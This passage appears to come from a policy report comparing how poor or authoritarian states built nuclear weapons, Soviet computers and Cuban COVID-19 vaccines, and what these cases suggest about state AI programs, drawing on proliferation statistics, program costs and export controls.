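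Air strikes have had mixed effects. The Osirak raid closed one route to a bomb but made Saddam more determined to find another. Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's suspected reactor apparently ended the project. The 2025 attacks on Iran destroyed far more than either of those raids. In 2013 Hymans predicted that bombing Iran would rally its scientists behind a weapon. With inspectors shut out, nobody outside the country can tell whether that has happened.

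Seventeen cases are enough to show that the later projects did worse, but not to show why. If ten successes fell at random among seventeen projects, the chance that the first seven would all be successes is

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11) = 0.006

or about 1 in 160. That treats Iran as a failure and ignores the fact that Hymans chose 1970 after seeing the data. Outsiders also ended some of the failures. South Korea gave up under American pressure, a war stopped Iraq and an air strike stopped Syria. Without those three and the undecided case of Iran, the later projects succeeded three times out of six, and the same calculation gives a chance of 7%. Bad management probably slowed many projects, but the data alone cannot separate it from everything else that changed after 1970.

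### How the same faults could damage an AI program

No one has compiled a similar list of state AI programs, so the argument depends on whether the same faults would matter in AI. Purchasing delays would do more damage in AI than in bomb-making. A centrifuge stored for ten years is still nearly as useful, but $100 million of AI chips would lose about $30 million of their value in a year spent waiting for a building. Officials who cannot judge a supplier may also pay for something they never receive. In the Chinese city of Wuhan, a district government backed Hongxin, a company founded in 2017 that promised to make advanced chips in a project worth about $20 billion. Its founders had no record in the industry, and the project collapsed in 2020 with its factory unfinished.

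False reporting has also occurred in computing. In 2003 Chen Jin, a professor in Shanghai, announced a Chinese-designed signal-processing chip called Hanxin and received large state grants. He had bought chips made by the American company Motorola and had workers scratch off the original markings. An anonymous accuser exposed the fraud about three years later. China could absorb both losses because other companies were working on chips, but a state with a single national laboratory would lose its whole program.

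Politicians can also push developers into bad technical choices, as Kamel did with centrifuges. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs failed repeatedly, which delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek belongs to a private investment firm and could change course. An official who owed his job to the ruler might have kept going and reported that all was well. A loyal but unqualified director can do particular harm in AI because someone has to decide, often within hours, whether to stop a failing run that has already cost millions.

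Censorship is a smaller obstacle than it may appear. A 2024 Chinese standard requires developers of public chatbots to reject any source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political dissent, but China's models are still close to the best. A government can also train a model on uncensored foreign text and restrict only what the public sees, though it must then trust the engineers with the text. Censorship does more harm where little has been published in the national language. Official secrecy may hurt more than internet censorship, because hospitals, armies and ministries that hide bad results from their superiors also produce false records for a model to learn from.

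Independent companies protect a country against any one person's mistakes. If Jafar chose the wrong method, no other Iraqi institution was free to prove it by building something better. Saddam's agencies competed, but each gained more from blaming the others than from producing results. Companies can also deceive their investors, but their customers may leave for a rival whose product works. A state that has driven out private firms, or allows only those run by the ruler's friends, loses this check.

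### Why AI may be easier to manage than a bomb

A ruler can test a language model much more easily than a uranium plant. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reproduced the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's best model of 2019, on eight H100 GPUs in 24 hours for $672. A team that cannot do something similar within weeks has serious problems, and its government can check. The government can also have officials compare the national model's answers with those of a free foreign model, without telling them which is which. Saddam Hussein had no such comparison for Iraq's uranium program and waited years for news of its progress.

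Test scores can mislead, however, because developers can train a model on the answers to a public test or present a renamed foreign model as their own. The tester therefore needs private questions and some independence. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model on Arena, the public ranking site, and outsiders noticed the difference within days because they could also try the released version. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for a secret military program. A bad score also does not show who is at fault. By 1987 everyone in the Iraqi project knew it was failing, which led to a hunt for someone to blame and the appointment of Kamel.

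A small team might also work in isolation from the state around it. A ruler could give a few hundred people, far fewer than a bomb project needs, good pay, their own generators and direct access to him. Bernstein repeats a story in which Stalin told his secret police chief not to discipline nuclear scientists: "You leave my physicists alone. We can shoot them later." Even if the story is untrue, such a team is safe only while the ruler wants its product, and it still depends on the state to import chips. Iraq's scientists had several years of relative freedom and used them badly, so isolation seems to work only if the team already knows how to run a project.

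### Building a system and using it

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer study whether a state can build a weapon, while Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied whether armed forces can adopt one. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial intensity and the organizational capital it requires. Financial intensity is how much the innovation costs, which matters less when civilian industry already makes the technology. Organizational capital is a force's capacity to change how it trains, promotes and fights. Horowitz thinks older organisations that have a fixed idea of their task and rarely experiment have less of it.

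Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and organisational change, and few navies have mastered them. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require only modest changes to the rest of the armed forces. Suicide bombing is cheap but disrupts established groups, which may explain why new organisations adopted it while the Provisional IRA, whose methods were long settled, did not. Horowitz's view of nuclear weapons is compatible with Hymans's, because Hymans describes the organisational difficulty of developing the weapon in the laboratory, while Horowitz describes the difficulty of absorbing the finished weapon into the armed forces.

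The table applies Horowitz's distinction to the four levels of AI ambition. The ratings are rough judgements, not his.

| Level | Financial cost | Organizational change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | billions of dollars a year and rising | great in the laboratory, little elsewhere until the model is in use |
| Lagging training | millions to hundreds of millions of dollars | considerable in the laboratory |
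| Adaptation | low | moderate, since offices need usable records and staff who check the output |
| Narrow application | low to moderate | from slight for a small hacking unit to great for a whole army |

Weak states can therefore afford the lower levels more easily than they can put them to use. Drone guidance software may be cheap, but an army that uses thousands of these drones has to collect images from the front, update the software often and let junior officers act on what they see. Rulers who fear a coup organise their armies to prevent that kind of cooperation. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how such regimes promote officers for loyalty, restrict training and discourage units from sharing information. Saddam Hussein ran much of his army this way until Iran threatened to defeat it in the 1980s. He then relaxed the restrictions on some units, and they fought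 noticeably better.

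## How poor states built nuclear weapons

Among poor states, China, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons, while Iraq and Libya did not. China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964, three years after a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Pakistan started its program in January 1972, weeks after it lost a war and, with Bangladesh's independence, more than half its population. It tested in May 1998. North Korea tested in October 2006, less than a decade after a famine that killed perhaps 600,000 to a million people. These three cases are evidence against the view that weak states cannot master complex technology.

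| | China | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build a bomb | 1955 | 1972 | around 1980 |
| First test | 1964 | 1998 | 2006 |
| Years to a first weapon | 9 | 18 | 26 to 29 |
| Income per head in the year of the test | $650 | $1,900 | $1,100 |
| Cost of building the bomb, share of GDP per year | just under 1% | 0.1% for the main laboratory alone | 0.3% at most |
| Main foreign help | Soviet Union, 1954–60 | China, 1981–86 | Soviet Union, then Pakistan from 1997 |

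The incomes come from the economic historian Angus Maddison's statistics, in 1990 dollars adjusted for local prices. On the same scale, income per head in the United States was about $11,700 in 1945. The 18 years for Pakistan end around 1990, when it probably assembled its first weapon. The range for North Korea depends on whether its 2006 test counts as a success.

### What the programs cost

Building the bomb took a small share of each country's output. John Lewis and Xue Litai of Stanford University estimated that China spent 10.7 billion yuan on its program from 1955 to 1964, a little under 1% of its output in those years. China also paid for a large army. *Cost of the Program*, a declassified CIA report, put China's military and related spending at around 10% of output, a somewhat higher share than in Britain or France.

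Pakistan has never published the cost of its nuclear weapons program. A. Q. Khan, who ran its uranium enrichment laboratory, said that he spent $20 million to $25 million a year, about 0.1% of Pakistan's output in the early 1980s. He had reasons to understate his spending, and his figure leaves out the atomic energy commission, which also worked on the weapons. A South Korean defence institute estimated in 2022 that North Korea's nuclear program had cost $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion. Even if North Korea had spent all of that before its first test, it would have spent 0.2 or 0.3% of its output a year. The whole sum is less than a quarter of the price of the hardware in Colossus.

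These figures are rough. The CIA's *Costing Nuclear Programs* warns that the price Americans would pay to reproduce a foreign plant may have little to do with the labour and materials used to build it. Estimates differed even for a French enrichment plant, with an official figure of about $1.0 billion and unofficial ones of $1.2 billion or more.

A nuclear program that takes a small share of output can still be a heavy burden on a country short of food. Chinese guidelines of July 1958, quoted in the essay *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, ordered that the country's other reconstruction projects "take second place" to the bomb. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who started Pakistan's program, had said in 1965 that Pakistanis would eat grass if they had to. In 1974 he said that Pakistan would not risk its economic future on a nuclear program if it were satisfied with its conventional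 arms (quoted in Debs and Monteiro, *Nuclear Politics*, 2016). The economists Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland found that North Korea's government cut its commercial food imports as foreign aid arrived in the 1990s, which freed hard currency for other uses.

Joshua Pollack argued in *Bombs and Dollars* (Arms Control Wonk, 2017) that total output may matter more than income per head. He listed the GDP of ten nuclear states in the year each first tested or could have tested. China was the poorest of the ten per head, but its economy was bigger than Britain's or France's had been when they tested. North Korea's, at $25 billion in 1990 dollars, was the second smallest, after Israel's in 1967. Pollack's figure for Pakistan, $139 billion, looks too low for 1998 and fits the mid-1980s better, but correcting it would not change his conclusion that resources are not the key.

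His list is less encouraging for poor states than he suggests. Israel was small but had a skilled population and French help. North Korea is the only country on the list that was both small and very poor. Maddison also adjusts for local prices, so his figures overstate what a poor state could spend on imported chips.

### Help from abroad

All three programs had foreign help, though none of them depended on it throughout. Soviet support for China began in 1954 as a peaceful program, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. The Soviets built a research reactor, helped China look for uranium and trained its specialists. Mao Zedong intended from the start to use this help to build a weapon. Moscow added direct help with weapons in 1957, after Mao backed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev against rivals who had tried to remove him. In an accord that October, the Soviet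 Union promised China a prototype bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Moscow broke the promise in June 1959 and recalled its technicians in the summer of 1960.

China had to carry on alone, at first during the famine, but it had institutions and Soviet equipment to build on. *China's Bomb*, a George Washington University thesis, argues that the program grew out of state-building between 1945 and 1955, which began under the Nationalist government that the Communists overthrew. Between 1958 and 1960, the Soviets also supplied key parts for two plants designed to make bomb material (Kroenig 2009, *Importing the Bomb*).

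Pakistan stole some of its technology. Khan had worked for a Dutch company that served a European enrichment consortium, and he returned home in 1975 with designs and lists of suppliers. France agreed to build Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium but pulled out in 1978 under American pressure. Kroenig writes that between 1981 and 1986 China gave Pakistan enrichment technology, bomb material and a weapon design, and that Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. The technicians also passed on tacit knowledge.

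Khan's network then sold much of the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya never unpacked most of what it bought, while North Korea eventually built a working enrichment plant. Both had the same supplier, so the difference came from the buyers. North Korea had sent scientists to train in the Soviet Union since the 1950s and had run a research reactor since the 1960s. Its 2006 test used plutonium from its own reactor, so Khan's technology contributed little to its first bomb.

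### How the three states treated their scientists

China's leaders protected their bomb scientists from a political upheaval that the leaders themselves had caused. Marshal Nie Rongzhen ran the advanced weapons programs. When the party debated in 1961 whether the country could still afford them, he argued for continuing, and Mao agreed. Nie also issued rules that reserved five-sixths of scientists' working time for science instead of political meetings, and he had army units send them food. From late 1962, a commission under the prime minister, Zhou Enlai, could order any ministry to deliver what the program needed. More than 900 factories, institutes and universities took part, according to official Chinese accounts.

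China exploded a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, a year into the Cultural Revolution, but the weapons program's protection from politics did not last. In 1968 a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading specialist in missile materials, and Zhou Enlai responded by listing scientists whom the army had to protect. China had finished its most difficult work just before the political violence spread to its laboratories.

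In Pakistan, Bhutto took Khan's enrichment project away from the atomic energy commission in 1976 and let a board of three senior officials approve its spending. General Zia ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto the next year but kept the program and most of its staff. Pakistan's civil service and army, both inherited from British India, gave the program a continuity that Libya's lacked. The program had lost its best physicist, the future Nobel laureate Abdus Salam, in 1974, when he resigned as the government's science adviser after parliament declared his religious community non-Muslim. Freedom from ordinary audits sped up work on the bomb, but it also weakened the state's control of the program and helped Khan run his export business.

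North Korea's nuclear scientists work under constant surveillance, but the state has rewarded them with food, status and, under Kim Jong Un, new apartments in Pyongyang. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, visited their main site several times between 2004 and 2010. He found capable engineers and, on his last visit, an enrichment hall far more modern than he had expected. The Kim family supervises the program closely, which should have ruined it if Hymans's theory is right. Hymans can point to how long the program took, but that is weak evidence of bad management because North Korea froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002 in return for fuel oil and other benefits.

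### Statistical studies of who gets the bomb

Three successes cannot show how much poverty lowers a state's chances, because they leave out the poor states that failed or never tried. Political scientists have therefore assembled data on nearly every country since 1945. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) classified states as exploring, pursuing or possessing nuclear weapons. They found that proliferation is associated with higher economic development, a threatening environment, no great-power protection and little foreign trade.

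*Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke 2006) separates having a weapons program from possessing weapons. In their 2007 article, Jo and Gartzke reported that security fears and technological capability help explain which states start a program, while security fears, economic capability and domestic politics help explain which states possess weapons. Their results suggest that a poor state with good engineers may start a program and then struggle to pay for it.

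Singh and Way, and Kroenig after them, used hazard models, which medical researchers also use to study survival. For a state that has no weapons yet, the model estimates

risk of acquiring them this year = baseline risk × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where each x is a characteristic of the state, such as its income, and each b says how strongly that characteristic affects the risk. Kroenig applied this to 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and added a variable for whether a state had received "sensitive" help, meaning help with weapon design, bomb material or the plants that make it. Its b was 2.09, so such help multiplied the yearly risk by exp(2.09), or about 8.

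Industrial capacity had a much larger effect. Kroenig used Singh and Way's measure, which counts a country as industrial if it makes its own steel and has more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity. Countries that met both criteria had about 31 times the risk of otherwise similar countries that did not. China, Pakistan and North Korea had all met them by the time they had a weapon. A bomb program seems to need a minimum of domestic heavy industry, which a country with a large population or a heavily planned economy can build while most of its people remain poor.

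Income per head had a weaker effect than industrial capacity. Across all countries, the likelihood of acquiring nuclear weapons rose with income up to a point and then fell. When Kroenig looked only at the 18 states that had a weapons program, income was no longer statistically significant, but industrial capacity still was.

These estimates are less precise than they look. Only nine countries acquired weapons in the period, and Kroenig's main model has nine variables. Statisticians often want at least ten events for each variable, because with fewer events a single case can change the result. Kroenig's findings held when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time. But the data stop in 2000, so North Korea, the hardest case for any theory about resources, does not count as a success.

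The effect of foreign help is also hard to isolate, because suppliers choose whom to help and may prefer states that look likely to succeed. When Kroenig compared recipients with similar non-recipients, the estimated effect grew, but he could not match states on how determined they were. Of the 12 recipients he lists, four now have nuclear weapons. His list includes Egypt, though he also cites it as a country that failed because it could not get substantial help. India, which was about as poor as China, tested a bomb without help he classed as sensitive.

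Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, criticised this whole line of research. They wrote that the start and finish dates of nuclear programs are ambiguous, and that researchers seldom check whether their findings hold with other dates. They also argued that many studies use poor proxies for concepts that are hard to measure, leave out prestige and bureaucratic power, or choose methods and data sets for convenience. They asked for more research on the outliers, which are the most informative cases for this report's question.

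How long North Korea took to build a nuclear weapon depends on what counts as having one. In the 1980s American intelligence agencies asked whether it would develop and test a weapon. By the early 1990s, according to a 2010 article by Hymans, they were asserting that it had weapons because it had allegedly accumulated enough material for one. By that standard North Korea succeeded in little over a decade, but Hymans counts 29 years.

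### Whether foreign threats make states inventive

China, Pakistan and North Korea all had reason to fear a stronger rival. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, traces China's decision to its confrontations with the United States, especially the 1955 Taiwan crisis. Mao told the Politburo in 1956 that China needed the bomb to keep others from bullying it. Pakistan had just lost a war to India, its much larger neighbour, when it began its programme, and North Korea faced American forces across its southern border.

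The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor built a general theory from this kind of observation in *The Politics of Innovation* (2016). New technology harms some domestic groups, such as the owners of older industries, and they lobby against it. Taylor argues that governments override this opposition when they fear foreign threats more than domestic conflict, a condition he calls "creative insecurity". The threat may be economic, because a country that must import food, fuel or weapons needs exports to pay for them. Taiwan, Israel and South Korea fit his theory well, since they became technological leaders while facing hostile neighbours.

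Pakistan and North Korea have faced threats for just as long and have not become innovative countries. Taylor's theory can explain Pakistan, where internal divisions would cancel out the effect of the threat from India. North Korea is harder to explain, unless its rulers fear their own people as much as they fear the United States. Both cases suggest that insecurity can sustain one protected project without improving the wider economy. Iraq's nuclear project, however, drifted during its eight-year war with Iran. Threats therefore seem to explain what a state attempts better than whether it succeeds.

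The type of government may also affect whether states pursue nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2012) disputed earlier findings that regime type has almost no effect, and concluded that dictators who hold power personally are more likely to seek the bomb. If Hymans is right about such rulers, the governments most eager to build a bomb are among the worst at managing the work. Richer states may choose not to try. Ballus, in a University of Chicago thesis, notes that Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb before Japan, Germany and Italy, all far stronger economies.

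A threatened state also has to survive until its weapon is ready. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) rates the danger each state faced, its strength against its enemies and the protection it had from allies. On its theory, enemies are likely to stop a weak, unprotected state before it finishes. China was allied with the Soviet Union in the early years of its program. The United States tolerated Pakistan's program for most of the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. North Korea had no such support from the United States, but it could threaten Seoul with artillery.

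### How frontier AI differs from a bomb

A bomb that worked in 1964 would still deter an enemy today, so a nuclear program could be slow and still succeed. China took nine years and Pakistan eighteen. A frontier AI program that slow would fall behind, because the cost of keeping up multiplies by about 2.4 every year. Aiming below the frontier gets easier over time, however, because the compute needed to reach any given level of performance keeps falling.

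A few dozen warheads are enough to make an enemy cautious, even while they sit in storage. A general-purpose AI model is useful only while it runs, so its owner has to keep paying for electricity, staff and replacement chips. These running costs make AI harder for a poor state, but nuclear forces have them too, because warheads need missiles, crews and maintenance. Global Zero, a disarmament group, estimated that North Korea spent $500 million to $700 million on its nuclear forces in 2010, or 2 to 3% of its output. That is about ten times its average annual spending on the program in the years before its first test. A narrow AI application, such as software that runs on a cheap chip inside a drone, avoids most of the running costs of a general-purpose model.

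After 1945, every state with a nuclear weapons program knew that a bomb could be built, and Pakistan received a proven weapon design from China. AI is easier in this respect. Engineers anywhere can read how others trained large models, and a government can download a finished open-weight model, which is closer to receiving a weapon than a blueprint. But forecasters have put too much weight on known designs before. According to Hymans, the economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within fifteen years even fairly unindustrialised countries would not find it difficult to make bombs. Most of the states that started nuclear weapons programs after 1970 failed.

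**Domestic labour or imported chips.** China built its bomb mainly with its own labourers, engineers and uranium, which it could pay for in yuan. Pakistan imported more, but Khan's reported budget was $25 million a year, which would buy only about 500 H100-equivalents at smugglers' prices. Pakistan's engineers also learned to make many of the parts they had first bought abroad. No poor state can do the same with AI chips, which even China cannot yet make in large numbers without foreign memory. A dictator can advance a nuclear program by conscripting labour and rationing food, but these powers do little to lower the price of processors, so AI is much harder for a poor state.

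Smugglers got a lot of nuclear equipment past export controls, and they get chips past them too. But Khan only had to smuggle enough equipment for one plant, which then ran for decades. A state that smuggles chips needs tens of thousands and has to replace them when they become obsolete. Heavy industry also helps less with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. The 5,000 megawatts in Singh and Way's measure would power five one-gigawatt data centres, but a country with that much electricity would still need chips to use them.

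Pakistan was about the eighth state to get the bomb and North Korea the ninth or tenth, depending on whether South Africa's dismantled arsenal counts, and both gained most of what they wanted. A nuclear weapon protects its owner because the enemy's cities are vulnerable, whatever arsenal the enemy has. The tenth-best frontier AI model is worth much less to its owner, though it can be good enough for a state with a limited purpose. Customers can switch to a better model, so it would earn little and its owner could not recover the cost of training it. In hacking, it may still succeed against a poorly defended target but do badly against a defender with a stronger model. It can also be useful as insurance against a foreign government cutting off access, or for a language that foreign companies neglect.

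## Computers and vaccines in poor or declining economies

Computers and medicines resemble AI more than a bomb does, because their makers have to keep producing them, replace equipment and match what rivals release. The Soviet Union tried for 40 years to keep up in computing and failed, although it had one of the world's largest economies. Cuba, a country of 11 million people under an American embargo, developed effective COVID-19 vaccines.

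### From Soviet designs to copies of IBM

Soviet computer engineers began well. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had an electronic computer running in 1951, and his BESM-6 of the late 1960s, which did about a million operations a second, stayed in use for two decades. But Soviet institutes designed many computers that could not run one another's programs. In 1964 the American company IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that all ran the same software. IBM spent about $5 billion developing it. According to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), System/360's modular design and well-documented standards made it easy for other firms to copy.

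In 1967 the Soviet leadership passed Resolution 1180/420, which made foreign computers part of a plan to start mass production at home. Cappiello writes in a University of Maryland thesis that foreign machines were already far superior by then. According to the CIA, the final decision to follow IBM's pattern came in 1969, when Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project. The computers were called Ryad, Russian for "series". Lebedev opposed copying IBM, and some of his colleagues wanted a partnership with the British firm ICL, whose engineers could have taught them in person.

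Copying avoided much of the cost of designing the machines and most of the cost of writing their software. By 1984 the Soviet bloc was probably using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978.

### Why the lag stayed at seven or eight years

In the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), analysts compared the dates on which equivalent American and Soviet civilian products first reached users. The first Ryad machines, modelled on System/360, came seven to eight years after IBM's. The second generation, modelled on IBM's System/370, was just as late. A copier's lag is roughly

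lag = time to obtain the original + time to work out its design + time to put the copy into production

Unless one of these periods gets shorter, a country that copies stays the same number of years behind. IBM was already selling System/370 when the first copies of System/360 appeared.

A lag of a given length does more harm in a field that moves faster. If performance multiplies by g each year, a follower L years behind has 1/gᴸ of the leader's performance. At 25% growth a year, a plausible rate for mainframe computers of that era, an eight-year lag meant a gap of about six to one. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a one-year lag means a gap of five to one.

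Copiers can sometimes surpass the original. Gene Amdahl, who had been the chief architect of System/360, left IBM and in 1975 delivered a compatible computer that outperformed IBM's own. He had the tacit knowledge, American suppliers and the Japanese firm Fujitsu as a partner. Soviet engineers lagged even when they designed their own machines. The Elbrus-1, whose structure resembled that of an American Burroughs computer from 1970, could in theory combine up to ten processors. Nearly all of those delivered seem to have had one, perhaps because the software to coordinate more was missing. The Elbrus suggests that the industry's more basic problem was in its factories, though Russian engineers often blame the decision to copy IBM for ruining it.

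| Technology | Estimated Soviet lag, late 1984 |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Software for large systems | 5–10 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |

These estimates leave out quality and quantity. For mainframes, the CIA thought that including them would add about four years.

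### Chips, quotas and secrets

A chip factory improves its yield, the share of its chips that work, by making huge numbers of chips and finding out which steps cause failures. Companies outside the Communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, from fragmentary information, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower, which would mean roughly 60,000 to 600,000. Low output therefore kept Soviet quality low, which in turn held back output.

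The Soviet Union struggled to produce computer memory even with a factory bought from abroad. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete plant in Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia, for making plated-wire memory, a robust type that suited military computers. The plant could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA traced the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals. The Japanese company itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

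Central planning made such problems hard to fix. Computer factories often have to change a design or order a different part at short notice, and the plan did not allow for that, so new products ran short of components. Factories had to meet quotas, often at the expense of quality, and managers gained little from trying anything new. The institutes that designed computers were separate from the plants that built them, and engineers sometimes had to redesign a product to suit the factory. Ministries also competed with each other. One made most of the country's minicomputers using chips from another, which decided in 1983 to sell its own minicomputers.

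Secrecy also led programmers in different institutes to write the same routines, because they did not know of one another's work. The CIA doubted that there were enough experienced programmers with security clearance to finish every priority project on time. The state's own officials worried that widespread computer use would weaken its control of information, so few people got to use a computer.

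### What export controls contributed

The United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, but some sales went through. In 1975 the Soviet airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac computers for its international reservations, at about $5 million each, Time reported. The Soviet Union got much of the rest by espionage and smuggling. According to the CIA's *Prospects for Soviet Military Technology and Research and Development*, the country had to keep acquiring Western technology to hold its military position, and if the flow stopped, reassigning researchers would not fill the gaps in some areas.

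Export controls therefore lengthened the lag, but they cannot account for all of it. Britain and France could buy American components freely, yet their computer companies also lost ground to IBM. The failure in Yerevan involved equipment the Soviet Union had bought legally.

Copying software was much easier than copying hardware. The CIA estimated that a team needed one to four years to reverse-engineer a microprocessor, while a novice with one copy of a program could quickly make as many more as he liked. A finished AI model resembles the program, and the chips used to train it resemble the microprocessor.

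### How the lag changed in the 1980s

American estimates of the Soviet lag covered different areas of technology, so it is hard to identify a trend. A 1983 assessment, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology about five years behind the West overall. It found that the gap had narrowed in nearly all key fields but was up to 15 years in some areas of computing. The March 1985 assessment found gaps of three to more than ten years and projected that the American lead would grow by one to three years by 1986. That November, the CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) put the lag in hardware at four to ten years. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* put the lag in information technology as a whole at five to ten years or more.

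Soviet 16-bit minicomputers came four to six years after the American originals. The American company DEC introduced the more powerful 32-bit type in 1978. The CIA expected a Soviet version by the end of 1985, but production began around 1987, about nine years after DEC's introduction. The lag seems to have grown as machines became harder to copy and to make. *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense* (Gannes, 1985) described the Soviet Union as having spent 40 years closing the military gap with the West and now at risk of falling behind again because of microelectronics.

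The lag did much less harm to narrow military projects. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed few of them. Soviet engineers put three computers on each long-range missile to make up for unreliable parts. Individual computers failed during test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that failed because the three-computer system did. The lag did hurt work on weapons that needed a great deal of computing, such as missile defence.

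### Russian research after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, the state that had paid for nearly all of this work ran out of money. Russia's research spending fell from about 2% of GDP in 1990 to under 1% by the middle of the decade, while GDP shrank by almost 40%, so the research budget lost roughly three-quarters of its value in real terms. Employment in research and development fell from 1.9 million people in 1990 to 0.9 million in 2000, and most of those who left took other work inside Russia. A foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave more than 20,000 scientists $500 each, which for many was about a year's pay.

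Demand for Soviet mainframes collapsed as soon as users could import personal computers. Some computer teams outlasted the state that had trained them, but only by finding foreign customers or employers. Part of the Elbrus group formed a company in 1992 and worked for the American firm Sun Microsystems. In 2004 the chipmaker Intel hired the group's leader, Boris Babayan, along with several hundred Russian engineers. Chip factories near Moscow sold simple circuits for watches and calculators to Asia.

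### How Cuba built a vaccine industry

Cuba entered biotechnology in 1981, when a few of its scientists visited a Finnish laboratory to learn how to make interferon, a protein that doctors then hoped would cure cancer. They made their own in Havana within weeks. Fidel Castro took a personal interest and opened the Center for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology in 1986. The aim was to depend less on foreign medicines, according to *¿Qué le quita el bloqueo a la industria biotecnológica y farmacéutica* by the Cuban state broadcaster CNC TV Granma.

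When Soviet aid ended, the Cuban economy shrank by about a third, but Castro went on building institutes. Outside estimates of the total investment are around $1 billion. Cuban scientists had developed the first effective vaccine against group B meningitis in the 1980s, and they followed it with a hepatitis B vaccine grown in yeast. The main institutes handled research, production and sales, so their scientists, unlike Soviet computer engineers, did not have to hand a design to a distant factory.

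In March 2020 Cuban health officials decided to develop their own COVID-19 vaccines, partly because they feared the embargo would keep them from buying any, according to *Application of Traditional Vaccine Development Strategies to SARS-CoV-2*. They used methods they already knew. Abdala, from the genetic engineering centre, contains a piece of the virus's spike protein made in yeast, which is much cheaper than making it in human or animal cells. The Finlay Institute, also in Havana, made Soberana 02 by attaching the same piece to tetanus toxoid, a harmless form of the tetanus toxin that strengthens the immune response. A related vaccine, Soberana Plus, served as a third dose.

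Each institute ran a large randomised trial, in which neither the participants nor the doctors knew who had received a placebo. In March 2021 the Finlay Institute divided 44,031 adults in Havana among a placebo group, a group that got two doses and a group that got three. The genetic engineering centre gave either three doses of Abdala or a placebo to 48,290 adults in south-eastern Cuba. Researchers calculate efficacy as

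efficacy = 1 − (rate of illness with the vaccine ÷ rate of illness with the placebo)

In the Abdala trial, 11 vaccinated people and 142 in the placebo group fell ill, at rates of 6.05 and 78.44 per thousand person-years. Efficacy was therefore about 92% (1 − 6.05 ÷ 78.44).

| Vaccine and place | Doses | Efficacy against any symptoms | Efficacy against severe disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdala, Cuba | 3 | 92% | 93% (moderate or severe) |
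| Soberana, Cuba | 2 | 70% | 75% |
| Soberana, Cuba | 3 | 92% | 100% |
| Soberana, Iran | 2 | 50% | 77% |
| Soberana, Iran | 3 | 65% | 97% |

*Efficacy and Safety of a Protein-Based SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* reports the Iranian results, which come from a trial of 23,959 people. They are a useful check because the Cuban developers ran the Cuban trials. The 92% figure for three doses of Soberana also rests on only 41 cases, because the trial's ethics committee ended the comparison early to offer the placebo group the vaccine as infections surged. Most vaccines were less effective against the Delta variant, which probably explains part of the gap between the Cuban and Iranian figures. Even so, three doses prevented nearly all severe disease in both countries. Cuba exported Abdala to several countries, including Vietnam, Venezuela and Mexico, but the World Health Organization did not list either vaccine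 for emergency use during the pandemic.

### The industry since 2021

The industry that made the vaccines can no longer supply most ordinary medicines. In June 2026 the head of BioCubaFarma, the state group that owns the institutes, said the group had failed to deliver about 300 of the 395 medicines it owed the health system (ACN's *Denunció Biocubafarma situación más compleja de su historia*). Generics are the hardest to make because their imported raw materials cost more than $250 million.

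The government blames the United States, which has blocked oil shipments to Cuba since January 2026. Power cuts last more than 20 hours a day, according to ABC Color's *Cuba cifra en 70 las muertes diarias por cáncer en el país* (2026). An American order of 1 May 2026 threatened foreign companies that deal with Cuba, and two large shipping lines then stopped taking new orders, CNC TV Granma reports. Before that, 34 foreign banks had refused or suspended transactions within a year. Cuba puts the industry's losses from the embargo at $134 million for the year to February 2026, but this figure comes from a report written to persuade the United Nations, and outsiders cannot check it.

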